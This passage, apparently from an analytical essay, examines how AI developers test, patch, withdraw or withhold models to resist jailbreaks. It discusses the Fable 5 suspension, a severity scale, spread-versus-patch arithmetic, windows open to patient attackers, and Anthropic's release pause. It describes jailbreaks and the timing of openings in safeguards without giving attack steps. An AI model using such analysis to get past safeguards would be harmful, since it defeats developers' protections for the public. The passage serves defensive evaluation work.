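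Disclosure follows the practice for ordinary software, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately and allows time for a fix. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far this practice can help with AI safeguards. AISI also reports the attacks it finds to developers and works with them on fixes. However, Anthropic notes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A programmer can often correct the faulty line of code, but nobody can identify a line in a neural network that makes it answer a disguised request.

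To repair Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% is a fixed-test result that covers one known technique, not the variations somebody might try next. Even for that technique, if the classifier stopped exactly 99% of attempts independently, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. Anthropic expects that whatever gets through will not be detailed enough to help a cyberattacker.

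Withdrawing a model is faster than patching it and works against jailbreaks that nobody understands yet. Anthropic could cut off all its users at once because the model runs on servers that it or its partners control. But Anthropic acted under a government order, so the example is weaker evidence that companies will withdraw models voluntarily. Anthropic judged the jailbreak to be minor, and without the order it might have left the model online while it trained the classifier. A company that has released an open-weight model can neither patch nor withdraw the copies that people have downloaded, so it cannot make a renewable claim about them.

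A claim also needs a date because the harm from a jailbreak changes over time. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Assessors consider how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can obtain it. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, scores 0 for availability. If somebody posts it online, it gets the full score for availability, even though neither the model nor the technique has changed.

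A jailbreak's severity rating can also fall as other tools improve. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became known in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, because no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak rates 0. Developers who use such a scale should therefore record which other tools existed when they assessed the jailbreak.

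### Time to patch and time to spread

Whether a renewable claim is good enough depends on how many people can use a jailbreak before it stops working. Suppose N₀ people know a jailbreak on the first day and the number doubles every d days. Each person needs L days with the jailbreak to get all the help they want, and the developers fix it after T days. The number who finish in time is

N₀ × 2^((T − L)/d) if L is less than T, and otherwise zero.

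The table uses invented figures, with ten people at the start and a doubling every two days.

| Time each person needs | Finished if the patch takes 4 days | Finished if the patch takes 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 39 | 1,262 |
| 3 days | 14 | 453 |
| 7 days | 0 | 113 |
| 30 days | 0 | 0 |

A project that takes a month fails under either patch time, but someone who wants a single working exploit may need only an hour. Even with the four-day patch, almost everyone who has heard of the jailbreak by then will have had time to finish such an attack. The patch still prevents most of the misuse that would follow over the next ten days.

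The patch time T is measured from when the first attacker has the jailbreak, not from when the developers hear of it. If a private group uses a jailbreak for 30 days before anyone notices, even a team that repairs every reported jailbreak within two hours has a T of just over 30 days. Faster repair would then barely reduce T, and the money would be better spent on detection.

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. This is a poor estimate of T for other cases, because the length also depended on when the government decided to lift the controls. The suspension stopped the technique from spreading among Fable 5's users while the engineers worked. If a developer leaves the model online during a 19-day repair, about 7,100 people could use a one-hour jailbreak, according to the formula.

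### Attackers who wait for an opening

A developer that patches quickly might want to report how much of the time its safeguards hold. Engineers calculate this measure, called availability, for power stations and computer networks. If somebody finds a new jailbreak after M days on average, and the developer takes an average of P days to fix it, the system is open to attack P/(M + P) of the time. If M is 30 and P is 3, that is about 9% of the time.

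For an ordinary user of a computer network, 91% availability means that the network will work on about nine visits out of ten. An attacker does not have to arrive at random, however. Someone who hears about new jailbreaks can wait until one appears. If jailbreaks arrive at a constant average rate, the chance that the system stays closed for a further w days is

[M/(M + P)] × e^(−w/M).

With the same figures, a patient attacker has a 67% chance of at least one opening within 30 days and a 95% chance within 90 days. Availability averages over moments and, like an average over prompts, assumes non-strategic sampling. It describes impulsive attackers fairly well, but for patient ones the developer has to compare how long each opening lasts with how long the attacker needs.

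Renewal may also become harder with each round. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, the AISI team has developed more sophisticated attacks, and expects determined adversaries to do the same. Repeating last month's attacks only tests whether the safeguard still resists those attacks, so testers have to look for new methods before each renewal, which makes frequent renewals a lot of work.

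AISI nevertheless sees a benefit in safeguards that eventually fail. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time, so other people will sooner or later have that ability without any safeguards. Strong defences on the leading models can delay this and create what AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies can prepare. The benefit depends on someone using that time.

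### Anthropic's pause on new releases

A developer can patch or withdraw a model after its public release, but it can also refuse to release the model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

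Amodei also announced a separate delay the same day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted this. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Of the two decisions, the pause on releases bears on jailbreaks, since its stated reason is the quality of the misuse classifiers.

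Amodei's wording implies that more capable models need more resistance. This is reasonable, because attackers will work harder when a model offers them more. In the earlier example, attackers were willing to spend two hours on average, and only 5% would spend six. If a more capable model raised the average to six hours, 37% would spend that long. To bring the share back down to 5%, the developer would need safeguards that take 18 hours to break.

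The pause shows that a company can hold a model back because of a test result and accept the commercial cost, as advocates of renewable claims have to assume. Pausing is also safer than releasing the model and patching it later, because a jailbreak can't spread among users who don't have the model. But Amodei did not say in his statement what the standard is or how far the classifiers fell short of it, so outsiders cannot check the decision or compare it with another company's. When the classifiers reach the standard, Anthropic will again have to judge from pre-release tests how well they will resist jailbreaks after release.

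Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards "and how they test them". Testing can lower the risk only if a bad result changes what the developer does, as it apparently did in this case.

### Data that would settle the question

Researchers could compare many models' test results before release with what happened afterwards. For each model, they would need a record of the testers' hours, skills, methods and failed attempts, and the version of the safeguards tested. They would also need the date of the first verified universal jailbreak after release, roughly how much effort people had spent by then, and how long the jailbreak took to detect and fix. Bounty programmes could supply much of this data if they asked all participants, not just the winners, to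 log their hours.

The easiest check is whether tests before release rank systems in the right order. Researchers could pair models released at around the same time and predict that the one that resisted testers longer would also last longer in public. Guessing would be right half the time on average, and would get at least 15 of 20 independent pairs right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be evidence that the tests predict resistance after release. Researchers would have to account for popularity, since a model with ten times as many attackers may be broken sooner even if it is harder to break.

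Developers could measure how fast attackers improve by keeping a copy of each release's safeguards and having new testers attack it every year without using any attack already published against it. Because the copy doesn't change, a drop in the time needed to break it from 500 hours in 2026 to 5 hours in 2027 would mean that attackers' methods and tools had improved about a hundredfold. Developers could then estimate how long a claim of resistance stays valid instead of choosing an expiry date arbitrarily.

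The claims are also testable. Suppose developers say that at most one in twenty of their monthly claims will fail before it expires. By the 3/p rule, they need 60 monthly claims without a failure to support this at 95% confidence. That would take one company five years, or five companies one year if their claims are similar enough to pool and fail independently. A failure that nobody noticed would count as a success, so the companies would also have to plant testers with new jailbreaks among their users and measure how many of the testers they catch.
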